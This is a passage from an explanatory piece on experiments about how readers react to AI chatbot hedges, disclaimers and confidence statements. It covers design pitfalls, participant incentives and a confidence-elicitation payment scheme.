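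Many answers from one reader give less information than the same number of answers from different readers, because a trusting reader will tend to believe every claim. The analysis has to account for this correlation between answers from the same person, as Kim and colleagues' did.

### What can go wrong

A test shows readers a disclaimer once, but regular users see it every day and stop noticing it. Even on a first reading, more than half of the sunscreen participants couldn't recall the warning. Sun and colleagues found a hint of what repetition does within a single session. Over ten rounds, people who kept seeing the model's answers and stated confidence became faster than the other groups at giving their own first answers, although they had been no faster in the first round. A team could show the disclaimer for several weeks, repeat the test, and compare the results with those for a disclaimer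 that appears only on claims without a known source.

Impersonal hedges also led readers to distrust true claims. When the AI was right, the hedges cut correct answers from 94.8% to 83.1%. The risk may be greater for readers who already distrust chatbots. They may benefit more from wording that shows why a claim is well founded than from another warning.

Paid participants have nothing at stake in getting the answers right. Kim and colleagues paid their crowd workers $5 for about 20 minutes, whether or not they answered correctly. People looking up their own symptoms may check more carefully, or may be too worried to check. Being watched also matters, since the 16 people who thought aloud opened sources in 64% of cases where sources were available, compared with 26% in the online Theta experiment.

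Money can at least give people a reason to state their beliefs honestly. Sun and colleagues used a scheme in which a computer draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below the person's stated confidence *c*, the person wins a prize if their answer is right. If the number is not below *c*, they win with a probability equal to the number. Someone whose true chance of being right is *p* has an overall chance of winning of *pc* + (1 − *c*²)/2, which is highest when *c* equals *p*. A person with a 70% chance of being right wins 74.5% of the time by saying 70% and only 70% of the time by saying 100%. The scheme requires a question with a right answer, so it works for the age of working women but not for the laziness of Mississippians.

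These experiments used old models. The medical answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023, Theta's from ChatGPT and Perplexity in the summer of 2024, and the confidence figures from GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.1. Two of the experiments also fixed the AI's accuracy at 50%. People's reactions to "I'm not sure" may change slowly, but the benefit of a hedge depends on how often the model is wrong, as the break-even figures show, and on whether it hedges in the right places. Readers also change. Weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year. A team that replaces its model therefore has to measure again how often the hedged and unhedged answers are right, and can then rerun the reader test with those answers.
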